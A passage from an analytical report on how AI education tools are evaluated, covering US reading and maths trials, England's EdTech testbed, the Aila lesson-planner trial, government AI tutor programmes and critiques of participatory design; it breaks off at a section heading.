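In Arkansas, the researchers could match pupils on only one autumn reading score, a rating of "ready" or "at risk", and each rating covers a wide range of readers. If the LitLab pupils were in fact 0.3 SD ahead of their matches in the autumn, and autumn and spring scores have a correlation of 0.7, they would have been 0.21 SD ahead in the spring without any tool. That would leave an effect of 0.17 SD from LitLab, almost exactly the average effect of reading technology.

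Volunteering adds to the problem, because a teacher who signs up for a study may already spend more time listening to pupils read than other teachers do, and parents who sign a consent form may read more at home. Either habit would raise scores, and the researchers had no data to adjust for it. They also left out 80 LitLab pupils, mostly White second graders, because they could not find close matches for them, so the result does not describe all LitLab pupils.

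With Goblins, the regular users may simply have been the keener pupils, and Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial to settle the matter.

*One Click Away* reports a Tennessee trial that randomly assigned pupils in remedial maths either to practise on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, or to have their usual lessons, so both groups included keen pupils. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that almost all the pupils tried Khanmigo and many asked it for the answer. When it replied with hints and questions, they largely stopped using it. Without random assignment, a study of regular Khanmigo users would have compared a small and unusually willing group with everybody else.

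The small gains in the trial were no bigger than those in earlier studies of Khan Academy without an AI tutor. This suggests that Khanmigo added nothing, though testing this directly would require a third group using Khan Academy alone. The usual lessons often included other practice software, so the trial compared one set of online exercises with a mixture of others.

Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, praised the study and said it matched what his organisation was seeing. He does not regret releasing Khanmigo before knowing whether it worked, and is confident that it did "no harm". He cites privacy, safe conversations, accuracy and the prevention of cheating, but these do not show whether the tutor was worth a school's effort. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo after evidence emerged that pupils were ignoring it. The tutor now appears inside the exercises, offers help automatically after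 a mistake, and gives little help to pupils who have not yet tried the problem. The Tennessee trial tested the 2023 version, so nobody can yet use its results to judge the new one.

Random assignment would also have removed the problem of volunteers in Arkansas. SETA-ED could have randomly chosen half of the 18 teachers to start in January and let the rest start a term later, so that volunteers were compared with volunteers. But with 16 LitLab pupils in each class and 15 per cent of the variation in scores between classes, detecting the typical effect of 0.16 SD would take about 250 classes, or perhaps half as many with a good test in the autumn. Quasi-experiments are practical because they can show cheaply which tools deserve such a large trial.

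### Boston University's rules for independence

Boston University's *Evidence-Based AI in Learning (EVAL) Industry Collaborative* sets out stricter rules for the developer's role in a study. The collaborative, based in the university's college of education, invites companies to submit AI tools for evaluation, with a prize package worth $150,000. It compares its role to that of the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews trial results before companies can sell a new medicine in the United States. Drug companies run or pay for most of those trials, whereas EVAL's researchers do the testing.

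Two rules protect its independence. The researchers commit to publishing every result. Companies may provide technical support, for which the researchers thank them in the acknowledgements, but they have no part in designing the study, analysing the data or publishing the findings. Under these rules, the four Colleague AI employees could have kept the platform running and helped teachers with it, but they could not have been authors.

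EVAL calls for teachers, pupils and families to be co-designers as well, and its rules allow this. A company can change its tool every week with a group of teachers, then hand over a fixed version for testing, but it can't use the co-design study as the test.

Companies can still choose whether to take part. EVAL selects tools that have a clear account of how they improve learning and a company able to support a rigorous evaluation. Accelerate's companies also agreed to be measured, which weaker competitors may have declined to do. So even if every result is published, the average will probably make the market as a whole look better than it is. EVAL promises to help companies "demonstrate impact, build trust, and accelerate adoption", but a company whose tool turns out not to work will get none of these, and that is when the commitment to publish will matter most.

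## England's national testbed and what it measures

England's government has decided to fund EdTech testing itself. Ministers say they most want to know how the tools affect children, but their advisers suggested starting with teachers' workload. The completed English trials of AI lesson planners measured teachers' time and the quality of lesson materials.

### From a nine-month pilot to a four-year programme

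The programme began in July 2025 with calls for volunteers. The Department for Education's *Expression of Interest* for companies described a pilot of about nine months, with 6 to 12 weeks of testing and a "light-touch" evaluation. Companies would have to share usage data from their tools.

In January 2026 the Education Secretary, Bridget Phillipson, announced another £23 million to turn the pilot into a four-year programme (*Education Secretary speech at Bett UK Conference*). She promised to track "above all" the difference the tools can make for children. The calls had opened less than seven months earlier, so she probably decided on the expansion before the pilot had finished. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported in *£23m expansion of edtech and AI pilot* that more than 1,000 schools and colleges would take part from September and that the EdTech sector had submitted over 280 expressions of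 interest. It was not clear how many schools had joined the pilot.

The department does not appear to have published any results from the pilot, so schools can't yet use it to find out which tools saved time, let alone which helped pupils. The advice the department received on how to run the pilot is public.

### Why the first studies would measure workload

That advice comes from the Department for Education's scoping report of December 2025, in which the Open Innovation Team set out what the pilot could test. The department's priorities were to cut workload, raise attainment, and include all children, especially those with special educational needs and disabilities (SEND). The team suggested that the first studies cover only workload. Covering all three would require more tools and schools, and more training, surveys and tests for teachers and pupils. Changes in workload would also be visible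 within 6 to 12 weeks, while changes in learning and inclusion would take longer.

The team is right that learning over a short period is hard to detect on a general test. If a tool made pupils learn maths 20 per cent faster for 12 weeks, an excellent result, they would finish 2.4 weeks ahead. Accelerate equated Goblins' lead of 0.11 SD with three months of learning, so 2.4 weeks is worth about 0.02 SD on a general maths test. Reliably detecting that difference would take nearly 40,000 pupils in each group.

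If the test instead covers only the topics taught in those 12 weeks, and pupils normally improve by 1 SD on it, learning 20 per cent more would add 0.2 SD. Detecting that gain would take about 390 pupils in each group. Both sample sizes should be higher to allow for pupils sharing classes, but the choice of test still changes the required sample a hundredfold. The Turkish maths trial detected the plain chatbot's harm after only four sessions per class because each exam covered what the class had just practised.

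Later in the same report, the team says that in-class tests of short-term learning "might be feasible" and prefers the tests schools already set during the year, because they add little work. So the short window made learning awkward but not impossible to measure. A survey about working hours was easier to organise, particularly for tools used in many subjects, where no single test would fit.

Teachers' workload is easier to measure, but it changes during the year anyway, and the pilot evaluations that the team describes need no comparison group. Marking piles up around mock exams, and Bolibruchova, Hugill and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessment of the education technology market in England* that schools' use of assessment software rises and falls with assessment periods. If a school tried a marking tool just after its mocks, marking time would fall whether or not the tool helped.

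The team is otherwise careful in its advice on measuring workload. It suggests asking about time on particular tasks as well as total hours, because a tool may cut marking time but leave teachers without the detail they need to plan the next lesson. It also says evaluators should check whether a tool marks correctly.

### Why marking tools came first

After choosing to focus on workload, the Open Innovation Team compared lesson planning, marking and administration, and recommended marking and feedback tools. Of the three, marking was the least pressing in the department's 2025 survey of teachers, in which 71 per cent of school teachers said they spent too much time on general administration, 41 per cent on lesson planning and 38 per cent on marking.

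The team had other reasons for focusing on marking. In another survey, 22 per cent of primary and 27 per cent of secondary teachers chose marking as the job they would most like to see reduced. Trials of AI lesson planning were already under way, while there was little evidence on marking. One study in Indian colleges had reported savings of 7.1 hours a week on grading, but the team rightly doubts that this figure would carry over to England. The government had also put £2 million into 14 AI tools for marking and feedback, and the team thought the testbed could help spread the good ones. That is a sensible use of public money, but the government would be testing products it had funded.

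Marking is also closer to pupils' learning than most paperwork, because teachers learn what a class has misunderstood by reading its work, and pupils can improve by acting on comments. The team acknowledges that AI marking might treat some groups of pupils unfairly, and suggests that teachers check it or use it only for work that doesn't count towards grades. A study that recorded only hours saved would not show whether the comments got worse or whether pupils read them. At Colleague AI's schools, few pupils resubmitted work after the AI had commented on it.

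A parallel pilot in further and higher education has slightly broader aims. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI in assessment* describes a year of trials of Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic at 38 colleges and universities. Jisc, the sector's digital services provider, is examining whether these tools can cut workload while protecting academic standards and students' experience.

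### Two stages, and the money for them

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, dates the expanded testbed to May 2026. In stage 1, a research partner appointed by the department will run up to 100 rapid evaluations in schools and colleges, with the EEF advising on methods. In stage 2, the EEF will spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials or other robust evaluations of the tools that showed the most promise. Both stages are meant to cover workload, learning and inclusion.

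Schools and funding both look tight. If each of 1,000 schools tries one tool, 100 evaluations would have ten schools each, while the scoping report describes about 25 as typical of a pilot. At the Open Innovation Team's estimate of £1 million to trial one tool, stage 2 could fund only seven trials. Fifteen trials would get about £467,000 each, so some will probably be small or use matched comparisons instead of random assignment.

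The EEF does test pupils' learning in some of its trials. Its research agenda lists 11 completed EdTech trials with results for attainment. Six found one to three months of extra progress, and five found no gain or a small loss. Results tended to shrink in larger trials. Accelerated Reader, a programme that encourages and tracks reading, added three months in its first trial and nothing in the second. The ABRA reading programme went from three months to two, though Stop and Think, which helps pupils with counterintuitive ideas in maths and science, stayed at two. Many of these programmes had looked promising enough to be trialled, so stage 2 is likely to produce a good number of failures.

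Leaton Gray (2026) raises a broader objection in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*. She suggests that England may have become "very good at answering the wrong questions", and that better evidence about interventions is not the same as overcoming disadvantage. The EEF's own reading of the research gives her some support, since it finds that EdTech's effects are mixed, and smaller and less certain for disadvantaged pupils. A trial that reports only an average could make a tool look effective even if it widens the gap between poorer pupils and their peers. Reporting results separately for poorer pupils would solve this problem but require larger samples. Even then, a trial of a tool cannot show whether a school would have done more good by spending the money on a teaching assistant.

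### Which tools stage 1 would let through

The Open Innovation Team defends starting with workload by arguing that later studies, with more time and more schools, can test learning. This works if every tool gets a later study, but in the two-stage programme at most 15 of the 100 tools will, and those will be the ones that did best in stage 1. A tool rejected in stage 1 for saving no time won't reach a trial that could show it teaches well.

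The EEF's announcements don't define "promise". The scoping report comes closer, saying that a pilot should test whether a tool shows enough promise on short-term outcomes to justify a full evaluation. None of the report's example success criteria is about learning.

Tests of workload or use could have misjudged two tools from earlier sections. Lumilo's smart glasses helped pupils with low scores learn more, but they would probably have failed a test of workload because they gave teachers more to do during the lesson. The plain chatbot in Türkiye might have easily passed a test of use, since pupils relied on it and didn't notice that they were learning less.

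Suppose 15 of the 100 tools are the best for learning, and the testbed promotes the 15 that save the most time. If time saved is unrelated to learning, about two of the best 15 will be promoted by chance. If time saved and learning have a correlation of 0.3, as teachers' ratings and learning did in the invented example in the first section, about four will. The testbed would reject the other eleven before anyone had tested a pupil.

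Stage 1 could include a short unaided test, although it would catch only large effects. For example, a trial could compare one class using the tool with one not using it in each of 25 schools. If 15 per cent of the variation in scores lies between classes and an earlier test explains half of the variation, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.24 SD, slightly more than the harm the Turkish chatbot did. The test would be too imprecise to rank 100 tools but could screen out the worst of them.

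The choice of measure matters more for the AI tutors the government is developing with schools, which could reach up to 450,000 children on free school meals. The government says in *AI Classroom Tutors* that it will measure their impact partly through the testbed. Teachers' working hours would not be a sensible measure of a tool that tutors pupils.

### Aila saved time, and few teachers noticed

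The most careful English evidence on AI and workload comes from a trial outside the testbed, of Aila, a free AI lesson planner from Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic, Aila suggests activities and an objective based on the National Curriculum, and the teacher refines the plan. In her January speech, months before the trial's results came out, Phillipson praised Aila for saving teachers "vital time".

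The Education Endowment Foundation reports that 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11 in 108 primary schools took part in the trial. For ten weeks in autumn 2025, the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) randomly assigned them either to a group encouraged to use Aila or to a comparison group that had to avoid it but could use any other AI tool. Teachers recorded their time in weekly diaries.

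The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports as its main result that teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, against 3.3 hours in the other group. The saving of 49 minutes, or about a quarter, is less than 2 per cent of the 50-hour week that full-time teachers in England report. Four in five tried Aila, but they used it for only about 7 per cent of lessons in an average week, and use fell during the trial. Fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning.

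These figures are hard to reconcile. If the lessons planned with Aila were typical, they would have taken about 7 per cent of planning time, or 14 minutes a week. Saving 49 minutes would require those lessons to take at least three and a half times as long as average to plan without Aila. This is possible, because teachers often reuse old plans and spend most of their time on the few lessons they write from scratch, and Aila is designed for those lessons. New teachers and those less sure of their subject, who presumably write more from scratch, saved the most.

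The other explanation is that teachers recorded less time because they knew they had been given a time-saving tool. The researchers found that teachers who used Aila more saved more time, even after leaving out the first week and half-term. This supports a real effect but doesn't establish its size, since keen users may also record less time than they spent. The EEF gives the trial a high security rating, and some saving is likely.

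Aila writes lessons from scratch, but many experienced teachers wanted to adapt what they already had. Co-design is meant to catch this sort of mismatch with how teachers plan early. Oak's chief executive, John Roberts, seems to accept the point. In Schools Week's *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026), he describes Aila as an experiment that Oak deliberately launched on a separate "labs" website in 2024.

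### Good resources, untested pupils

To check that speed didn't lower quality, the Education Endowment Foundation planned for an independent panel to judge lesson resources without knowing whether Aila had helped make them. The panel found that resources from the Aila group were no worse. This is a much better check than asking users, whose enthusiasm for the tool could bias their answers.

The two aims of NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* are to measure preparation time and the quality of resources, and the researchers did not test pupils' learning. A worksheet can be as good as another and still work less well if the teacher hasn't thought through the mistakes pupils are likely to make. The EEF also worries that handing over all lesson planning may weaken teachers' expertise.

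That worry is greatest for new teachers, who saved the most time and are still learning to plan. In the Turkish trial by Sungu and colleagues, scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. That result may not apply here, because new teachers aren't necessarily weak ones and Aila is a more specialised tool. But it is a good reason to test their pupils before recommending Aila to new teachers.

The ChatGPT trial by Roy and colleagues, which the EEF published in December 2024, had asked its comparison group to use no AI.

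| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Science, pupils aged 11 to 14 | All subjects, pupils aged 7 to 11 |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI tool except Aila |
| Planning time, compared with that group | 69% | 76% |
| Time saved each week | About 25 minutes | About 49 minutes |
| Use over ten weeks | Fell | Fell |
| Quality of resources | No detectable loss | No worse |

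Aila's saving is smaller as a percentage, but its comparison group could use ChatGPT, so the trial measured what Aila added to the tools teachers already had. The saving is larger in minutes because primary teachers plan for more subjects.

The next trial, the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, follows the same pattern. From February 2027, the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, will give some college departments a short guide to Microsoft's AI assistant and compare planning time and the quality of resources. The Behavioural Insights Team wrote the guide with advice from academics and college staff, and will also evaluate it. This is a weaker arrangement than Aila's, where a separate organisation, NFER, tested the tool Oak had built.

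The EEF has separately set aside £2.5 million to study how generative AI affects learning, including whether pupils hand over thinking they need to do themselves. It invited bids in 2026 for up to four projects with pupils aged 13 to 15. That research could show what the testbed should look for in a pupil-facing tool, but the results will come well after the first rapid evaluations have started.

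### What companies could prove

The department has also paid for a review of the evidence companies already have. The Chartered College of Teaching, the profession's membership body, ran the pilot of the EdTech Evidence Board from April 2025 to March 2026. According to the College's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026), a small number of companies would submit portfolios of evidence on how well their products support teaching and learning, and a trained panel would judge the portfolios against set criteria. Seven board members then had to ratify the outcomes, according to the College's *EdTech Evidence Board appointed board announcement*.

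Lucas (2026) reported the pilot's findings in September in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'*. Many companies made claims about their products, most of which were "impossible to substantiate", and the evidence was often fragmented and poorly matched to what schools needed. The pilot was too small to describe the whole market, but the market overall may well be worse, because companies that agree to have their evidence inspected are probably more confident in it than the rest.

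A portfolio review can show that a claim is weak, but testbeds are supposed to produce the evidence to strengthen it. If a company's stage 1 evaluation measures only hours saved, its next portfolio will have good evidence on workload and the same gap in evidence on learning.

Ministers now also plan to certify products. In October, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported that the scheme would assess products against standards to help schools choose safe tools. In November, *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) added that the department would run it in-house and might make it a legal requirement if too few companies joined. Safety is one of learners' interests, and schools need help judging it. But a busy head teacher may take an official certificate as a sign that the tool also teaches well.

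### What schools buy by

In polling that the scoping report cites, 87 per cent of teachers wanted clear proof that EdTech works. But when school leaders named what influences their spending on technology, 91 per cent chose budget and 76 per cent chose evidence of best practice, which can mean a recommendation from a nearby school.

In a June 2026 study for the department, Bolibruchova and colleagues examined how this works in practice. They interviewed people from 20 schools and 24 suppliers, along with 14 other experts, and analysed data on 1,123 companies with a combined turnover of about £6.5 billion a year. Schools relied on informal sources of evidence in a fast-changing market. Few had a good way to evaluate a tool after buying it, and the data they got from suppliers was inconsistent. Twenty schools can't represent the whole country, but the Evidence Board's findings suggest that even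 a diligent school would have struggled to find better evidence.

Sales of assessment technology are growing fastest, at about 18 per cent a year against 8.8 per cent for the whole market. The researchers think this is because schools want to cut workload. Sales of personalised learning tools, which are meant to teach pupils directly, grew by only 3.1 per cent, although investors put £187 million into their makers, more than twice the companies' yearly turnover.

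Schools are already buying marking tools to save time, so the scoping report's choice of time as the outcome would add evidence where demand is strongest. That evidence could help, because the Aila trial suggests that teachers can save time without feeling that much has changed, and a head teacher who went by staff opinion might cancel a useful subscription. But a school can check a marking tool's effect on time fairly easily, by asking staff to keep diaries for a term and having half of them start using the tool later. Checking its effect on learning takes hundreds of pupils in comparable classes. Few schools have that many, but a national testbed with 1,000 schools does.

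## England's co-created AI tutors and the critique of participation

The national testbed takes products that companies have already built. In a separate programme, the Department for Education wants teachers to help create AI tutors that would work one-to-one with pupils. Critics argue that people involved in this way can shape a tool but are not asked whether they want it.

### The promise of 450,000 tutored pupils

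The government announced the plan on 26 January 2026 in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*. Teachers and companies would create the tools together from the summer term. Trials in secondary schools would follow later in the year, and schools could have the tools by the end of 2027. Ministers justified the plan by pointing to inequalities that are hard to dispute. One in four disadvantaged pupils gets at least a grade 5 in both English and maths at GCSE, the exams pupils take at 16, compared with more than half of their peers. Richer families are also far more likely to pay for tutors.

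The announcement cites evidence from human tutors that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by about five months. On the Education Endowment Foundation's scale, that is about 0.4 SD. *One Click Away* estimates the effect of a full year of active use at 0.14 SD for Tennessee pupils who practised with Khan Academy and its AI tutor, about a third of what the government hopes for.

The figure of 450,000 is the number of pupils on free school meals who could use the tutors, not a forecast of how many will. The January announcement gave this figure for Years 9 to 11 (ages 13 to 16), but the programme's web page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, gives it for Years 9 and 10. State schools have roughly 600,000 pupils in each year, about a quarter of them on free school meals, which makes about 450,000 in three year groups and 300,000 in two. If pupils tried the tutors at the same low rate as University of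 Maryland students tried their study assistant, about 67,000 of the 450,000 would ever use one.

### Who had a say, and when

The department consulted companies first. It met suppliers on 18 February and then asked them to fill in a form to "help us shape the commercial strategy", according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026). In the spring, *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* gave companies until 5 May to register their interest and said that officials would also approach selected companies directly.

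In June the government chose eight companies, which it calls Pioneers: Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the eight were to share £2.88 million, an average of £360,000 each. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) counted only six companies, all British.

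Teachers joined the process next. Companies chosen in June had only a few weeks of the summer term left, so most of the work in schools is unlikely to have started before the autumn. *AI Classroom Tutors* describes companies and their partner schools improving the products together, with an emphasis on how a tutor can draw on lesson content in and outside the classroom.

Teachers are also writing example classroom conversations, and criteria for scoring a model's replies, for national benchmarks that a model will have to pass before it goes into a trial. The January announcement said benchmarks would give parents and teachers confidence in the tools pupils use, but the programme page says that for now they are not meant to tell schools whether a tool is suitable. In August, Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) reported that a consultancy had won the contract.

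| Stage | Who took part | What they could influence |
|---|---|---|
| January: the decision to have AI tutors, for whom and by when | Ministers | All of it |
| February: talks with the market | Companies | How the department would contract with them |
| May and June: selection | Officials and companies | Who would build the tools |
| From the summer term: co-design | Companies and teachers at partner schools | How a tool behaves and fits into lessons |
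| Benchmarks | A consultancy, an expert taskforce and teachers | What a model must do before a trial |
| Trials | Pupils, as users | The results |

This sequence leaves out tutors, and in June they complained about it. Kenney reports that they wanted the department to talk to them before any rollout and feared the tools would lack human oversight and put children's safety at risk. Tutors have an interest in the outcome, because the tools may compete with them. But they also know more about one-to-one teaching than almost anybody the department had consulted, and the best trial of a Pioneer's tutor supports their point about oversight.

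By early December 2026 the department did not appear to have published results from any of the promised trials. Google had left the programme after failing to agree on contract terms with the government, according to Schools Week's *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*. The government said it would not offer one supplier better terms than the others, and Google did not answer questions. That same week the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was to co-manage the programme. It was not clear who would take over its share.

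### The Eedi trial kept a human in charge

Eedi runs a maths platform that links each wrong answer on a multiple-choice question to a known misconception. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Pupils who got the first question of a short unit wrong received a pre-written hint, a text chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to hints or tutoring, then randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human or the AI. In the AI sessions, a human tutor read every message before the pupil saw it and could edit or replace it.

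| After the help | Hint | Human tutor | AI, with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any of the follow-up questions right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row comes closest to an unaided test, because pupils answered that question before any further help. The AI's lead over the human tutors there is 5.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the researchers put the probability that the AI sessions were better at 93.6 per cent. But the outcome is one multiple-choice question on a neighbouring topic. The trial also can't show the effect of a term with either kind of tutor, because a pupil might get a human in one session and the AI in the next.

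The tutors approved 74.4 per cent of the AI's 3,617 messages unchanged. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Their edits drew on knowledge the model lacked. The largest group of edits, 44.3 per cent, changed the pace of the conversation, often because the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5 per cent changed the tone, for example by greeting a pupil the tutor had met before or removing emojis that pupils found fake.

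Eedi's *AI in Education #7* suggests that the AI did better because it had instructions to make pupils find their own mistakes, while the human tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it as fast as they could. One tutor said the AI gave the kind of feedback she would like to give if she had more time. If that is right, human tutors might gain some of the same advantage from smaller groups or a reminder to slow down.

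So the evidence is encouraging for an AI tutor when a human tutor checks every message before it is sent. This would be expensive to offer to hundreds of thousands of pupils, though one human tutor can supervise several chats at once. Eedi hopes to let the AI run by itself, with a moderator stepping in when a conversation goes off track, but the trial did not test that system. Without supervision, pupils would have received the quarter of messages that the human tutors thought needed changing, including the questions that were exasperating the pupils.

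### The larger successor

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 pupils in ten schools over 12 weeks, and Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registers the plan. Each pupil stays in one of four groups for the whole trial:

- standard Eedi content, with no tutor;
- an AI tutor that knows the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception;
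- the same AI tutor with the pupil's past results and earlier misconceptions as well;
- a human tutor working without AI.

The main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardised test from a company other than Eedi or Google. The trial also gives pupils' gains time to build up, so it fixes the main weaknesses of the first trial. With the planned group sizes, it could reliably detect a gap of about 0.17 SD between an AI group and the human group. But tutors still check every message in both AI groups, so this trial won't test an unsupervised tutor either.

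Eedi promised the results for summer 2026, then for the start of the school year. They do not appear to have come out by early December. Trials often run late, and Eedi has committed to publishing whatever it finds.

### A teacher against a chatbot for forty minutes

A study from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the University of Cambridge's publishing and exams arm, seems to point the other way. It appeared in the British Journal of Educational Technology, and Tes reported it on 1 December in *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026). The organisation's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* calls AI teaching fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

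The fullest figures are in a report by the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报, *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026). The researchers recruited students aged 16 to 18 at one English college and randomly assigned them to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher, or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The students worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds. The AI and the teachers gave hints rather than answers.

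Students taught by teachers solved the most problems and had the largest drop in perceived difficulty between rounds. The AI group reported more effort than the teacher group. Afterwards, 19.2 per cent of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8 per cent of the teacher group and 32 per cent of the search engine group. The groups did not differ in their willingness to take on more hard problems.

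Those percentages match 10 students out of 52, 3 out of 52 and 16 out of 50, so the groups differ by only a handful of answers. The analysis of problems solved covers 149 students. More importantly, the students had help with the problems, so the count measures aided performance. In the Turkish maths trial, the pupils who did better in practice did worse or no better in the exam. The Cambridge study shows that teachers got more students through hard problems in forty minutes, but not that those students could do more alone the next week.

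*StudentBench* (2026) did test students working without help, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors on the GRE, an American exam for entry to postgraduate courses. The human tutors taught by live video and the AI by text, and neither saw the final test questions. People applying for postgraduate courses will probably work with any competent tutor, but thirteen-year-olds who are behind in maths may not.

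Most pupils on free school meals in England have no tutor, so an AI tutor that is worse than a teacher could still be much better than what they have now. Whether the programme is worth funding depends on what else the money could buy, such as human tutoring, which England subsidised in schools through the National Tutoring Programme until 2024.

### Williamson's objection

Ben Williamson, who studies education technology and policy at the University of Edinburgh, argues in a 2026 article that the programme never asked the larger question. Downes (2026), a Canadian education writer, summarises the article. Williamson calls the English approach "experimental futuring", in which government first builds a prototype to show that an AI tutor is possible, then pilots it in schools, and finally scales up a standard version with expected effects on schools nationwide.

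The prototype shows that an AI tutor can be built, the pilot shows whether it can work in a classroom, and the standard sets out how every version should behave. Each step takes the one before it as settled, so no one ever has to decide whether English schools should have AI tutors. By the time there is evidence to discuss, the discussion is about which tutor to use and under what rules. Williamson writes that this runs against the idea of AI as "a social and public problem deserving of wider democratic deliberation". Dawson College's *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* summarizes the argument more bluntly, saying that the approach locks in a model of AI in schools that industry has shaped.

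A plan to give software to poorer children because richer ones have human tutors might narrow the gap in grades and still seem second-class to some parents. Others will care most about who keeps the record of their child's mistakes. No trial, however large, can settle these questions, so they call for deliberation. An essay published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, draws on the scholar Mike Ananny to argue that society should not hand such problems to private interests.

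Much in the English programme fits Williamson's account. Ministers set the date and the number of pupils before any trial. The Pioneers' contracts pay for research on "a high-quality standard for AI Tutoring Tools", according to Find Tender's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, so the standard is the purpose of the exercise. Ministers invited companies to bid to develop AI tutors, whereas they consulted the public on children's use of social media, a consultation the January press release lists among the government's other recent measures.

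"Locks in" is too strong, though. According to the same notice, the contracts do not cover any tutoring tools, which would have to be bought separately. The £2.88 million is £6.40 for each of the 450,000 pupils, a small sum for a government to write off. Google and one of the two departments in charge are already gone. Downes doubts that AI will develop linearly enough to suit a sequence of prototype, pilot and standard. If he is right, the standard may be out of date before schools use it.

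Williamson also says less about pupils who already use AI outside any programme. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* cites a National Literacy Trust survey in which 66.5 per cent of people aged 13 to 18 used AI to support their literacy and learning. A long public debate about whether to have AI tutors would leave these pupils with general chatbots in the meantime, and the plain chatbot in Türkiye harmed the pupils who practised with it. This is a good argument for acting soon, though it doesn't explain why the government could consult companies in February but not parents.

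### What the people consulted may decide

Criticism of weak participation long predates England's AI tutors. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen involvement in American federal programmes, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens. The bottom rungs are manipulation and therapy, where officials try to win people over or correct their attitudes. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein calls these tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but cannot make sure that anyone acts on their views. The top rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

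On this ladder, the teachers at partner schools are somewhere around consultation or placation. They can advise a company about its product every week, and a sensible company will often listen. Partnership would require an agreed rule for settling disagreements, such as a teacher's right to have a feature removed before the trial, and the department's public descriptions of the programme don't include one. The tutors were below the "informing" rung when they complained. The companies ranked highest because they could leave the programme, a power nobody offered the teachers.

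Arnstein admitted that real programmes don't divide neatly into eight rungs. A more serious problem here is that her ladder describes residents deciding about their own neighbourhoods, while teachers with full control over an AI tutor would be deciding about other people's education.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) applied the argument to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes the often unpaid and unnoticed effort of improving a system, and justice means a lasting relationship in which people share power. They warn of participation-washing, in which a company can get people's labour and a round of consultation, then present the result as just. Teachers at partner schools who help to fix a product that the company later sells are doing work, and whether the company or the department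 pays for it is some indication of how each regards them.

Whether the programme is participation-washing depends on what ministers use the teachers' involvement to justify. "Co-created with teachers" may well become a fair description of the tools. But it would be participation-washing if ministers offered it as a reason to have AI tutors at all, since teachers had no say in that decision, or as proof that the tools are safe, since teachers can't establish that by taking part. The press release comes close to the safety claim with the phrase "safe AI tutoring tools co-created with teachers" in its summary, though it also includes a commitment to testing.

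Two later papers look at what participants in AI projects actually get to decide. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They describe involvement ranging from consulting people, through including and collaborating with them, to letting them own the system. Most current practice is near the consulting end. Their framework covers what is open for discussion as well as who takes part, so it suits the English programme well. Participants there can discuss how a tutor uses Monday's lesson, but not the age group, the deadline or whether the tutor should exist.

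*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes participation that improves a system's performance, participation that improves the process of building it, and participation in which a community works out together what it wants. One of its examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that recorded speakers of te reo Māori, used the recordings to develop speech technology and refused to hand the data over to outside companies. The speakers' community could refuse because it held the data. English schools hold similar data in their records of pupils' wrong answers. A group of schools that owned those records jointly could set conditions for every Pioneer, including the right to withdraw.

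In *Adaptive Systems, Adapted Children*, the critic Tanya Zalar makes a related point about this programme. Once the model of learning behind a tool is fixed, she argues, co-creation and testing "operate within it, not on it". The January announcement already describes that model, in which the tutor finds gaps in a pupil's knowledge and gives more practice until the pupil catches up. A teacher who thinks her pupils mainly need to talk about maths with each other can improve the practice questions but can't propose a different kind of tool. This is a real limit, but a fairly mild one if the model is good, and practice with feedback has better evidence behind it than most ideas in education.

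### Where the pupils stand

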